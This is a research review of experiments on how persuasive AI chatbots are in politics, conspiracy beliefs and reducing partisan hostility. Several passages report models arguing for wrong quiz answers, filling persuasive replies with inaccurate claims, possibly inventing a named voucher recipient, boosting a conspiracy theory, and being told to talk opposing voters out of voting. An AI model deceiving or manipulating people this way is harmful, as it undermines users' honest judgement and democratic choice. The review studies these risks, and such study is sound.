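Two explanations are possible. False claims might persuade better, perhaps because an invented statistic can fit the argument perfectly. Or a model that produces many claims might run out of good ones and start adding doubtful ones that don't make it more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the British government institute that helped run the experiments, offers the second as a possible explanation and warns against concluding that inaccurate claims are more persuasive.

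The data tend to support the second explanation. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and this did not make it more persuasive. However, that test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points over the ordinary facts prompt.

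Someone who wants to persuade honestly may lose little persuasiveness by being accurate, as long as true and relevant facts are available. But a developer who trains or selects a model purely for persuasion will probably get a less accurate model, even without intending to.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the measured effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among participants who had initially disagreed with the stance. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, four times the usual number, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average conversation.

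### Does a conversation beat a written message?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model moved participants' opinions further than reading a 200-word message from the same model, although a written message can also present facts. The conversation's advantage was 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5, or roughly 40 to 50 percent.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. They ran two experiments with GPT-4, each with about 1,850 Americans. One was on immigration and the other on how far teachers should bring political views into the classroom. Participants received a single general message, a single message tailored to their background, a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview". In the interview, GPT-4 asked questions meant to help participants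 talk themselves into the other view, without offering arguments of its own. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

Most of these treatments moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The general message did about as well as the tailored one and the direct conversation. The motivational interview did worst, and on immigration it had no detectable effect. Deep canvassing also did poorly in the British experiments, and both techniques depend on listening and hold back new information.

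So both groups of researchers found little benefit from tailoring, and they disagree only about conversation. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- *Content.* Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of taking part in a discussion, and checked that the core arguments were much the same in every format. In the British experiments, nothing kept a nine-minute conversation from containing far more facts than a 200-word message.
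- *Time.* Participants in the American experiments spent at most a few minutes on the message or chat.
- *Style.* The instructions for the direct conversation told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which probably meant fewer facts per reply.
- *Precision.* An advantage of 40 to 50 percent on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would be only 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could have missed it. Still, their single messages sometimes did better than the conversations, so there was no hint of an advantage to miss.

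The first explanation seems the strongest because it fits the link between claims and persuasion. If it is right, a conversation persuades better because it gives the model room for more evidence, and perhaps because the model can choose evidence that answers the person's own objection. Giving people a written text as long as a typical conversation, with the same number of claims, could separate these two causes, but neither team did this.

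*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared models with human persuaders. It tested whether models' lead over people was larger in conversations than in single messages, and found no significant difference. This result doesn't show whether conversation itself is more persuasive, because if it helped models and people by the same amount, the lead would stay the same.

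Hölbling and colleagues' test also rests on only 12 comparisons from seven studies, and the paper counts four of them as conversations in one place and five in another. When they accounted for the type of model and the topic together, conversation came out far ahead, by about half a standard deviation. But that calculation estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and they warn that it may fit chance patterns, so it adds very little evidence for either side.

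The American experiments also give evidence on whether persuasion makes people less hostile. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether people on the other side of the issue were reasonable and deserved respect. Most of the treatments that changed participants' opinions on the issue did not change their view of opponents. Only the two kinds of conversation about schools improved it, and in those, GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of different views, so respect for opponents was part of the message.

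### Models against human persuaders

Unlike the studies described so far, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with people doing the same job. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either one of 354 human persuaders or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers could win bonuses for accuracy, and human persuaders could win them for getting their assigned answer chosen.

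When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent when a person argued for it (d ≈ 0.38). The gap was small for correct answers (88.6 against 85.1 percent) and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped the easiest questions. It was larger for wrong answers (45.7 against 35.4 percent).

These percentages overstate the persuaders' effect, because many people would have chosen the assigned answer anyway. A clearer comparison is with people who worked alone, who got 70.2 percent right. When Claude argued for the right answers, accuracy rose to 82.4 percent, and when it argued for the wrong ones, accuracy fell to 55.1 percent. Human persuaders raised it to 78.0 percent and lowered it to 62.4 percent. Claude's truthful arguments therefore raised accuracy about one and a half times as much as the human persuaders'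 did, and its deceptive arguments lowered it almost twice as much.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question, while the humans were about as persuasive throughout. The experiment had Claude give bad advice half the time, and quiz takers may have learned to discount what it said. The researchers think Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. Its messages were also longer, at 29 words against 13 for the humans, and some of its lead could come from writing faster than a person can type.

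A trivia question is also an easy case for persuasion. Someone who doesn't know which of two answers is right has good reason to follow a partner who sounds sure, and loses nothing by doing so. People are more attached to their opinions on immigration or taxes. The result may therefore apply better to a customer asking a factual question than to an argument about politics.

Hölbling and colleagues included an earlier version of this experiment in their meta-analysis, which found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The difference was g = 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09, where g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. But results varied between studies much more than chance would produce. The average combines single messages by GPT-3, which came out in 2020, with live conversations with Claude, and 5 of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or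 GPT-3.5. It is therefore a fair summary of the early research but a poor guide to newer models. Hölbling and colleagues finished their search before the 2026 experiment in which a model out-persuaded human experts in typed dialogue.

### Frontier models against campaign advertisements

Political campaigns rarely have the staff to talk with every voter, so the relevant comparison for them is between a chatbot and an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made that comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, using two experiments at Yale with 19,145 participants. In the first, in August 2025, people either chatted with one of four models or watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case. The outcome was the share of people who ended up on the side the message argued for, so the numbers below aren't comparable with those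 from Hackenburg and colleagues, which are points on a scale.

The chatbots raised support for offering illegal immigrants the lower resident tuition at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. The video on that issue didn't play because of a technical fault, so the researchers took an estimate from an earlier study of theirs and adjusted it for differences between the participants, which put the video's effect at 5.9 points. That earlier study, which used an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between the chatbot and the advertisement.

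| Model | Tuition (percentage points) | Minimum wage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human advocate on video | 13.5 | 5.9 (from the earlier study) |

The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.4 points, so models with neighbouring ranks are hard to tell apart. In a second experiment in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each argued against the participant's existing view. From both experiments, Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models persuade most and Grok least. Developers have since released newer models, and two versions of GPT-4o differed enough that the ranking may change with the next update.

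The comparison favours the chatbots because they could use more words. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. This is a real advantage of chatbots, but it means the experiment can't show that they argue better word for word.

Chen and colleagues also reused the exact prompt that had worked best in Britain, which calls for facts and evidence. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. The other three models in the first experiment gained one or two points at most, which could be due to chance. Across both experiments, the prompt helped Claude and Grok but hurt GPT, so whether asking for more facts helps depends on the model. Newer models may already fill their replies with evidence when told simply to persuade, which would leave the extra instruction little to add, but this wouldn't explain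 why it did harm.

In the first experiment, every chatbot argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. An ordinary request was enough to get commercial models to do political persuasion, without special training.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, someone told the model to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audits what models do without such an instruction. The researchers generated everyday conversations between models and simulated users, varying the topic, the model and the way the user responded, and looked for persuasive techniques in the models' replies. They compared those replies with ones from models told to persuade, and with people's answers to similar queries.

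Like other work with simulated users, the audit measures the model's behavior and can't provide an effect size to compare with the others. But it covers a much more common situation. Few people talk to a chatbot instructed to change their politics, but very many ask one for advice, and a slight push in ordinary answers would reach them without a campaign having to target them.

### Getting people to take part

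The main obstacle to deliberate persuasion is getting people to read what the model writes. Participants in these studies were paid to do so, and in the British experiments about 97 percent of them stayed to the end. Outside a survey, a chatbot discussing the minimum wage has to compete for attention with everything else on a person's phone.

A campaign's cost per changed mind is roughly the cost of getting one person to take in the message, divided by the chance that it changes their mind. In the Yale results, the chatbots were 1.5 times as effective as the video on tuition fees (20.3 against 13.5) and 2.3 times as effective on the minimum wage. If those ratios held outside the survey, a chatbot would be cheaper only when drawing one person into a full conversation cost less than 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as getting one person to watch a short video. The real difference in cost could easily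 be larger, because a video can play before something the viewer already wants to watch, while a seven-turn conversation needs someone willing to type.

Hackenburg and colleagues, citing the earlier Yale study, similarly note that the conditions under which models persuade best, long conversations full of evidence, may be the hardest to bring about in ordinary life. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues supports this. People chose their own topics, and the chatbot's persuasion had little effect on their political views. AISI also reports little evidence so far that anyone is using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

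Getting people's attention is easier when they already have a reason to talk. Someone disputing a bill or asking for medical advice has started the conversation and will read the answer closely without being paid to. The effects from paid experiments may be a better guide to those conversations than to an election campaign, although someone disputing a bill is also more likely to be angry than the participants in these studies were.

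## Persuading people who start out opposed

Much of the work on persuading opponents follows an experiment on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of typed messages, answering the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and about a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint of the belief scale. The effect was still there two months later. Many researchers had thought evidence could do little to change such beliefs.

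Pennycook and Rand then tried the method on elections with a larger team. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the people who started out opposed were voters who preferred the other candidate.

### How far opposing voters moved

In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. Half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half chose a personal quality such as integrity. Everyone wrote why their choice mattered and how they thought the candidates differed. These answers became the opening message to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump.

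The researchers instructed the model to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based", to begin by gently acknowledging the person's views, and to use analogies. The model received the participant's ratings and could search the web for current information. It tried to move each participant toward its candidate. It also encouraged people who already preferred that candidate to vote, and tried to talk people who preferred the other candidate out of voting. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, but the researchers described it to them as neutral and non-judgmental.

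*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and a pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. The larger shift is roughly four times the effect of video advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Both shifts are before-and-after changes, and the experiment had no control group that chatted about something neutral. Participants were randomly assigned to one of the two bots, and those who talked with the Trump bot ended 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked with the Harris bot, with a margin of error from 2.0 to 3.7.

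The bots did not talk opponents out of voting. Opponents' stated likelihood of voting barely changed, while it rose by two to three points among supporters of the candidate the bot was promoting.

The shifts were much larger in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), where Waldron reports that opposing voters moved by about 10 points. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand suggests that Americans had already heard so much about both candidates that new arguments had less effect. This is plausible, but the countries differ in many other ways, including their party systems, and nobody assigned voters to hear more or less about a candidate beforehand.

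An experiment in Massachusetts fits Rand's explanation and is the clearest test with strong opponents. Shortly before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had about 500 residents discuss a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, which most voters had probably heard few arguments about. This time, a control group talked with a bot that argued cats are better than dogs. Among 99 people who had rated their support below 20 out of 100, those who talked with a bot that argued for legalization ended 14.8 points higher than the control group. The sample is small, so the true effect could be from 6 to 24 points. Strong supporters who talked with a bot that argued against the measure moved by only 5.6 points.

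### What remained a month later

More than a month after the American experiment, 84 percent of the participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the initial change in preference remained, slightly less than Hackenburg and colleagues found for policy issues.

This estimate comes from how well each person's change right after the conversation predicted their change a month later, not from comparing the two groups again. In that comparison, about a quarter of the effect seems to have remained, which would be less than one point on the scale and can't be distinguished from zero.

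The researchers used simulations to argue that the plain comparison often misses small but real effects. That is a fair point, but their method would also count people who changed their minds for other reasons as evidence of lasting persuasion. Writing out their views, for example, might have made some people think again. The researchers consider this unlikely, since only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings.

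One difference between the groups did last. A month later, people who had talked with the Harris bot were 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked with the Trump bot (margin of error 0.4 to 5.5). The same comparison for Trump voting showed a difference of almost exactly zero. Overall, the evidence that American voters stayed persuaded is much weaker than the evidence that conspiracy believers did. One possible reason is that voters kept hearing from both campaigns until election day.

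### Which tactics worked

Lin and colleagues had two language models score every conversation for the bots' use of 27 tactics, including storytelling, appeals to anger and building rapport. The bots most often used politeness and evidence. In the American data, politeness, evidence and replies to the person's own arguments were all associated with larger changes in preference.

These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. A model tends to match the tone of the person it is talking to, so a participant who was friendly and open to persuasion may have drawn friendlier replies. The bots also had instructions to be respectful and fact-based. In the journal's published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), reviewers Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu asked whether the bots' manner reflected anything more than these instructions.

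In response, the researchers added the Canadian and Polish experiments, where they randomly varied the prompt. The table shows the difference in candidate preference between people who talked with the two opposing bots, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Instructions to the bots | Canada (points) | Poland (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Use no facts or evidence | 4.2 | 2.2 |
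| Don't tailor replies to the person | not tested | 8.4 |
| No advice on how to persuade | not tested | 8.1 |

Removing facts reduced the bots' effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. The other two changes made no statistically significant difference. Bots without advice on how to persuade used much the same tactics as the others, except that they told fewer stories. This partly answers Nai and Vargiu, because it means the models argue politely and with evidence even when they aren't prompted to.

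However, the prompt that banned facts also forbade "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" and any persuasion based on reasons. Another reviewer called it "extremely lobotomizing". One resulting message compared Mark Carney, Canada's Liberal leader, to a ship's captain in rough water and then to a skilled gardener. The experiment therefore shows that bots persuade opponents much better with arguments than without them, but it can't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning.

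Costello, Pennycook and Rand reached a similar conclusion about conspiracy theories in a 2025 follow-up. According to Lin and colleagues' replies to the reviewers, the conversations had worked specifically because of the facts and evidence in them. This contradicts politically motivated reasoning, a popular theory in psychology that people dismiss facts that threaten their side. If such dismissal were the main obstacle to persuasion, evidence should have been least useful with opponents, but opponents changed their views the most.

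The evidence on replying to a person's own reasons is mixed. Such replies were strongly associated with persuasion in the United States, but in Poland, bots told to ignore the person's concerns did nearly as well as the standard ones, which fits Argyle and colleagues' results on tailored messages. But the Polish estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9, so tailored replies could account for over half of the effect. Even the bots that didn't tailor their replies had to briefly acknowledge the person's last message before returning to their own points, which may have helped them persuade.

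None of these experiments made a bot deliberately rude, so the evidence that politeness helps is only correlational. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) drew the hopeful lesson that "civility and facts still matter." The experiments support the claim about facts, but Lin and colleagues list the effect of politeness as a question for future work.

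In a randomized comparison, conversations about policy persuaded Americans slightly more than conversations about the candidates' personal qualities.

### Inaccurate claims and false beliefs

The bots' claims were mostly accurate, but less so when they argued for candidates on the right. Lin and colleagues had a Perplexity model with web search rate the bots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. The Trump bot scored 22.5 points lower than the Harris bot. Under the standard instructions, right-leaning bots scored about 6 points lower than left-leaning ones in Poland and about 2 points lower in Canada. The researchers found the same pattern when they had twelve other models write opening replies to American participants. Rand's explanation, quoted in 404 Media, is that models learn from the internet, where right-leaning claims are more often inaccurate.

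The researchers tested the ratings in two ways. On 207 news articles, the scores from a Perplexity model agreed with professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. A group of 801 people, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, leaned toward agreeing with the model's verdict on each of 80 statements from the conversations.

But the published examples show that the scores measure one-sidedness as well as factual error. A passage praising Harris's transparency got 0 out of 100, partly for being "subjective and heavily biased", and so did a passage praising Trump's integrity. In another example, the Trump bot told the story of a named mother in Las Vegas whose son had benefited from a school voucher. The rating included criticism of the passage for leaving out the drawbacks of vouchers, but nothing about whether the woman exists. The scores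 are therefore a better guide to differences between bots than to the share of statements that were false.

Inaccuracy did not seem to make the bots more persuasive. The Trump bot was no more persuasive than the Harris bot, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about character. This evidence is again correlational, because Lin and colleagues didn't vary accuracy at random.

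A bot can still persuade people of things that are false. In early 2026, Costello and colleagues reported experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief in it rose about as much as it fell when the model argued against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to spread the theory. But these participants, like the quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, did not start out opposed. Someone who firmly rejects a false claim may be much harder to persuade.

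### Knowing that the partner is a machine

Telling people that they are talking with a machine seems to have little effect on whether its arguments change their minds. Waldron describes a study by Rand, Pennycook and colleagues in which a chatbot's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking with a human expert. Lin and colleagues cite two experiments that presented the source as either a human or an AI and found no significant difference in how much beliefs changed.

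This is evidence against the idea that people change their minds because they think machines are objective. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher suggests a version of this idea, that facts are more persuasive from a chatbot because people see humans as more fallible. Her explanation could still hold when chatbots are compared with ordinary people, since a human expert also carries authority.

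The AI label matters more for how people feel about the conversation. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, summarize earlier experiments in which people read replies to someone in distress. Readers who didn't know who had written the replies often judged the models' as more empathic than people's. But recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI than when they believed a comparable one came from a person.

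One way to reconcile these results is that people can judge an argument by its content, but they feel heard only if they believe someone is listening. If so, the label should make a bot only slightly less effective at correcting a mistake about tax policy and much less effective at comforting or calming someone. None of the experiments described here compared the two directly, so this is a guess.

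People also object to the practice itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a campaign's plan to contact them about an issue they considered important. The contact was randomly described as coming from either a human campaigner or a chatbot, and as intended either to inform or to persuade.

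People in both countries found campaign contact less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions when it came from a chatbot or aimed to persuade. They also trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. The researchers suggest that people object to persuasion and to chatbots for different reasons. An open attempt to persuade may provoke reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom. A chatbot may violate people's sense of who should talk to them about politics, since a human campaigner can hold real convictions and answer for what they say.

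Participants judged a description without talking to the chatbot, so their disapproval might fade after a good conversation or grow after a bad one. Still, the findings show a drawback that persuasion experiments don't measure. A campaign could move some voters by a few points but lose the trust of many others who only hear that it uses chatbots.

Language models seem to be less persuasive when people suspect them of favoring the opposing political party. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Before the conversation, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources from the opposing party. For one group, the warning came with a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, beside a politician from that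 party. Perceived bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral. In an exploratory analysis, they also found that the bots in their Canadian experiment had larger effects on people who trusted AI more. A campaign that openly labelled its chatbot as partisan might therefore get smaller shifts than 3.9 or 10 points.

### From opposed to hostile

The opponents in these experiments were often only mildly opposed, so a bot that can move a Trump voter toward Harris may not be able to handle someone who is furious. In Canada, the researchers used preference ratings to class people as supporters of one leader or the other, so someone who leaned only slightly toward Poilievre, the Conservative leader, counted as an opponent of Carney. Even the strong opponents in Massachusetts disagreed about a drug law and had no quarrel with the bot.

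They had also agreed to talk. The American participants came from online panels that pay people to take part in studies, and the researchers asked them to be open and honest. Of the 2,457 who completed the opening questions, 94 percent finished. The platform saved only complete conversations, so Lin and colleagues can't tell when the others left or what they had typed. Dropout rates were similar for both bots, which makes it less likely that dropout skewed the comparison between them, but the sample may still be missing the angriest people.

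An angry person is also likely to differ from these participants in ways that made the bots less persuasive. A customer who thinks a company has cheated him has good reason to see its chatbot as biased, much like the Americans who had read the warning about ChatGPT. And if he mainly wants someone to listen, a message full of accurate figures, the tactic that worked best on opposing voters, could backfire. It could seem like both unsolicited advice and a dismissal of his emotions, which Kumar and colleagues list among the responses that make people feel unheard.

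Lin and colleagues report people's warmth toward the other side, but not their anger. In Poland, people who talked with the bot for Rafał Trzaskowski, the centrist candidate, rated his voters 5.1 points warmer than people who talked with the bot for his right-wing opponent, Karol Nawrocki. The difference for Nawrocki's voters was 4.5 points. In Canada, the differences were 3.9 points for Conservatives and 2.2 for Liberals. These differences are all well below the 10-point gaps in candidate preference.

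These averages include people from both sides, so part of the difference may come from supporters growing fonder of their own side. For the Canadian Conservatives, however, the effect was larger among people who started out colder toward them. That is more encouraging than what Argyle and colleagues found about respect for opponents, but the change is still small, and none of these bots was meant to make people like the other side.

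## Experiments on reducing hostility between groups

Psychologists have long held that people come to like an opposing group more after meeting its members under good conditions. In politics, such meetings are hard to arrange because most partisans avoid the other side. In July 2026, Lira Luttges and colleagues reported five experiments, with a total of 3,960 Americans, on a substitute they call synthetic contact, in which people chat with a model that plays a typical supporter of the other party. Unlike the bots in the election experiments, this one did not promote a candidate, and the participants' task was to find out what the other side thinks.

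### Would people rather talk to a bot?

The first experiment measured how much unpleasantness people would accept to avoid talking to a political opponent. Each of 608 participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute chat about immigration and time spent writing about their own death. Software adjusted the writing time until the participant found the two options equally bad. Half expected to chat with a live member of the other party, and half with a bot. Everyone had to carry out their final choice, which discouraged bluffing.

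On average, people rated a chat with a human as equal to 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, and a chat with a bot as equal to 5.06 minutes (d = 0.34). The abstract's claim that partisans would endure "almost twice as long" to avoid a human is based on these averages. The medians were 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant minded the two kinds of chat about equally. Most of the difference came from a minority who would go to great lengths to avoid a human opponent. A bot may be the only partner they would accept, which is a good reason to offer one.

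The people who did chat with a live opponent disagreed about immigration, but nobody insulted or swore at their partner.

### Corrected beliefs and warmer feelings

In the second experiment, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated six statements about green consumption from 1 to 5, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible." They also guessed how a typical member of the other party would rate them. Democrats thought the typical Republican opposed green products, with an average guess of 2.16, but Republicans were mildly in favour, with a real average of 3.73. Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, close to the real 4.15.

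Participants then spent ten minutes with GPT-4o, which played a member of the other party. Afterwards, Democrats' guesses were an average of 0.63 points closer to the truth, and Republicans' were 0.16 points closer. Warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points on the 100-point thermometer. The experiment had no control group, so part of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

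The bots did not represent real partisans accurately. When the researchers put the six statements to the Republican bot, it averaged 3.08, well below real Republicans. It still helped Democrats, because their own guesses were further off. The Democratic bot also exaggerated, by 0.43 points, but individual Republicans' guesses had been off by about 0.70 points on average, some too high and some too low. An exaggerated bot can therefore improve people's beliefs if they start out more mistaken than the bot, but it could make their beliefs less accurate if they already judge the group well.

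The third experiment, with 679 Democrats, added the two control groups, who debated cats and dogs with a bot or played Space Invaders. After ten minutes, warmth toward Republicans averaged 29.2 among those who had talked with a Republican bot, 17.0 among those who had debated pets and 17.1 among the players, so the pleasure of a chat can't explain the result. The standard deviation was 22.3 in the contact group and 19.8 in the pet group, so the effect size is

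$$d = \frac{29.2 - 17.0}{\sqrt{(22.3^2 + 19.8^2)/2}} \approx \frac{12.2}{21.1} \approx 0.58$$

That is a medium effect, though a rating of 29 is still cold. The Democrats who talked with the Republican bot also played a neutral policy researcher during the chat, and that role alone may have made them somewhat more fair-minded.

### A choice to meet a real opponent, and the week after

People can give a rating without having to act on it, so the fourth experiment gave them a choice they had to carry out. After talking for five minutes with either an opposing-party bot or the pet bot, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of writing about their own death. Of those who had talked with the opposing-party bot, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had talked with the pet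 bot.

The difference is narrowly statistically significant and amounts to about one extra person in seventeen. It also depends on an odd alternative, since people outside an experiment can avoid a political opponent by doing something pleasant. The result suggests that the chat made some people slightly more willing to meet the other side, but it doesn't show that they would seek out such a meeting.

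The fifth experiment tested how long the warmth lasts. Among 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with the Republican bot raised warmth by 9.75 points compared with the pet bot. A week later, 924 of them answered again, and the difference had shrunk to 1.03 points, which can't be distinguished from zero. Many ratings were bunched near the bottom of the scale, which makes averages unreliable, so the researchers also compared participants' ranks. By that method, about a fifth of the effect remained.

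Combining this follow-up with one from the third experiment gave a small effect after a week (d = 0.12), and a larger one among the more extreme half of the participants (d = 0.26). The researchers had not planned that analysis, so the larger effect in particular needs a new test. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people could repeat the conversation, as they can with a bot but rarely with a human opponent. None of the five experiments tested whether repeating the conversation increases the effect.

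### Bots that break the link between party and opinion

People from opposing parties usually also disagree on issues, so it is hard to tell whether party or disagreement matters when they talk. With a bot, researchers can vary party and position separately. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Each participant picked a political issue and wrote down a position on it. Participants then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 bot that spoke as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either shared or opposed their position.

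Kim and colleagues expected hostility to fall most after conversations that broke the usual pattern, in which an opponent agreed with the participant or a fellow partisan disagreed. They measured hostility as warmth toward one's own party minus warmth toward the other. Before the conversations, this gap averaged 47.5 points. The table shows how three kinds of conversation compared with a chat with an agreeing bot from the participant's own party.

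| Bot | Change in the warmth gap (points) | Main source of the change | Satisfaction with the chat (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | Warmer toward the other party | −0.28 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | Cooler toward own party | −0.80 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | Warmer toward the other party | −0.71 |

The opposing-party bot that agreed with participants had the largest effect. People who talked with it also saw the two parties as 9.6 points closer on the issue, on a 100-point scale. The own-party bot that disagreed narrowed the gap in how much people liked the two parties, mostly by making them like their own side less. That change lowers the standard measure of polarization, but it isn't really a reduction in hostility toward opponents.

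The result for the opponent who disagreed is doubtful. It disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the bot's position, and they suspect it was partly due to the bot being instructed to stay civil.

None of the conversations made participants' own positions more or less extreme. This is unsurprising for the bots that agreed, since they gave participants no reason to change. But people who met disagreement from their own party also kept their positions, even though their feelings about the party changed. So feelings toward a group can change without persuasion on the issue. Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found the reverse in 2025, when most of their messages and chats changed opinions on policy without improving respect for opponents. In the newer experiment, participants instead changed their beliefs about where each party stands.

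People's opinions and their feelings toward the other side can also change together. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans argue with GPT-5.1 about a political issue, some for their own view and some against it. Those who defended their own view heard the bot argue for the other side. They moved toward the bot's position and came to see people who hold it more favourably, and both changes were larger than among those who argued against their own view. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the shift in opinion could account for about 15 percent of the larger gain in feeling, so most of that gain seems to have come from something else.

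These effects were also short-lived. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 1,627 people answered again after at least four weeks, and nearly all the differences between groups had disappeared. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, feelings had rebounded after two weeks, although the follow-up questions were about people on the other side of a different issue.

Another obstacle is that people can close a chatbot they don't enjoy. Participants were most satisfied with the bot that shared both their party and their opinion, which did the least to reduce polarization. Satisfaction was only about a quarter of a point lower with the opposing-party bot that agreed with them. Participants who had talked with an opposing-party bot were also less willing to have more political discussions, but each group was asked about discussions with the party its bot represented. They were rating future talks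 with opponents, while the comparison group was rating talks with members of its own party, so the difference is weak evidence about whether the chat itself had put them off.

### Rewording messages between two people

A model can also suggest rewordings while two people talk to each other. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and paired people who disagreed about gun laws. In some of the pairs, one person received help from GPT-3. At every other turn, the software held back that person's message and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit any of them, or keep the original. Writers accepted two thirds of the suggestions.

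The suggested rewordings mainly benefited the other person in the conversation. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion felt 4 percentage points more understood and respected, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents on gun policy in general. The second figure rose to about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four suggestions, though only 44 percent of participants had one that long. People who received suggestions did not rate their own conversations any better. This is expected because a rewording is designed to make the reader feel heard.

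Argyle and colleagues found that the assistant, as intended, caused no additional change in opinions on gun laws. When they contacted participants again almost three months later, the effects had disappeared.

GPT-3 is now a very old model, and later work has studied larger groups. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) tested AI-suggested messages in small groups that discussed controversial topics and could regroup between rounds. Suggestions that accounted for the relationships in the group kept communication positive even when opinions differed.

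Discussion may also become politer but more one-sided when people use a model on their own. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that ChatGPT led people to write replies that leaned more toward the politics of the post they were answering, while hostility and toxicity fell across the community. The study was observational, so the cause is less certain than it would be in an experiment.

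### Models as mediators

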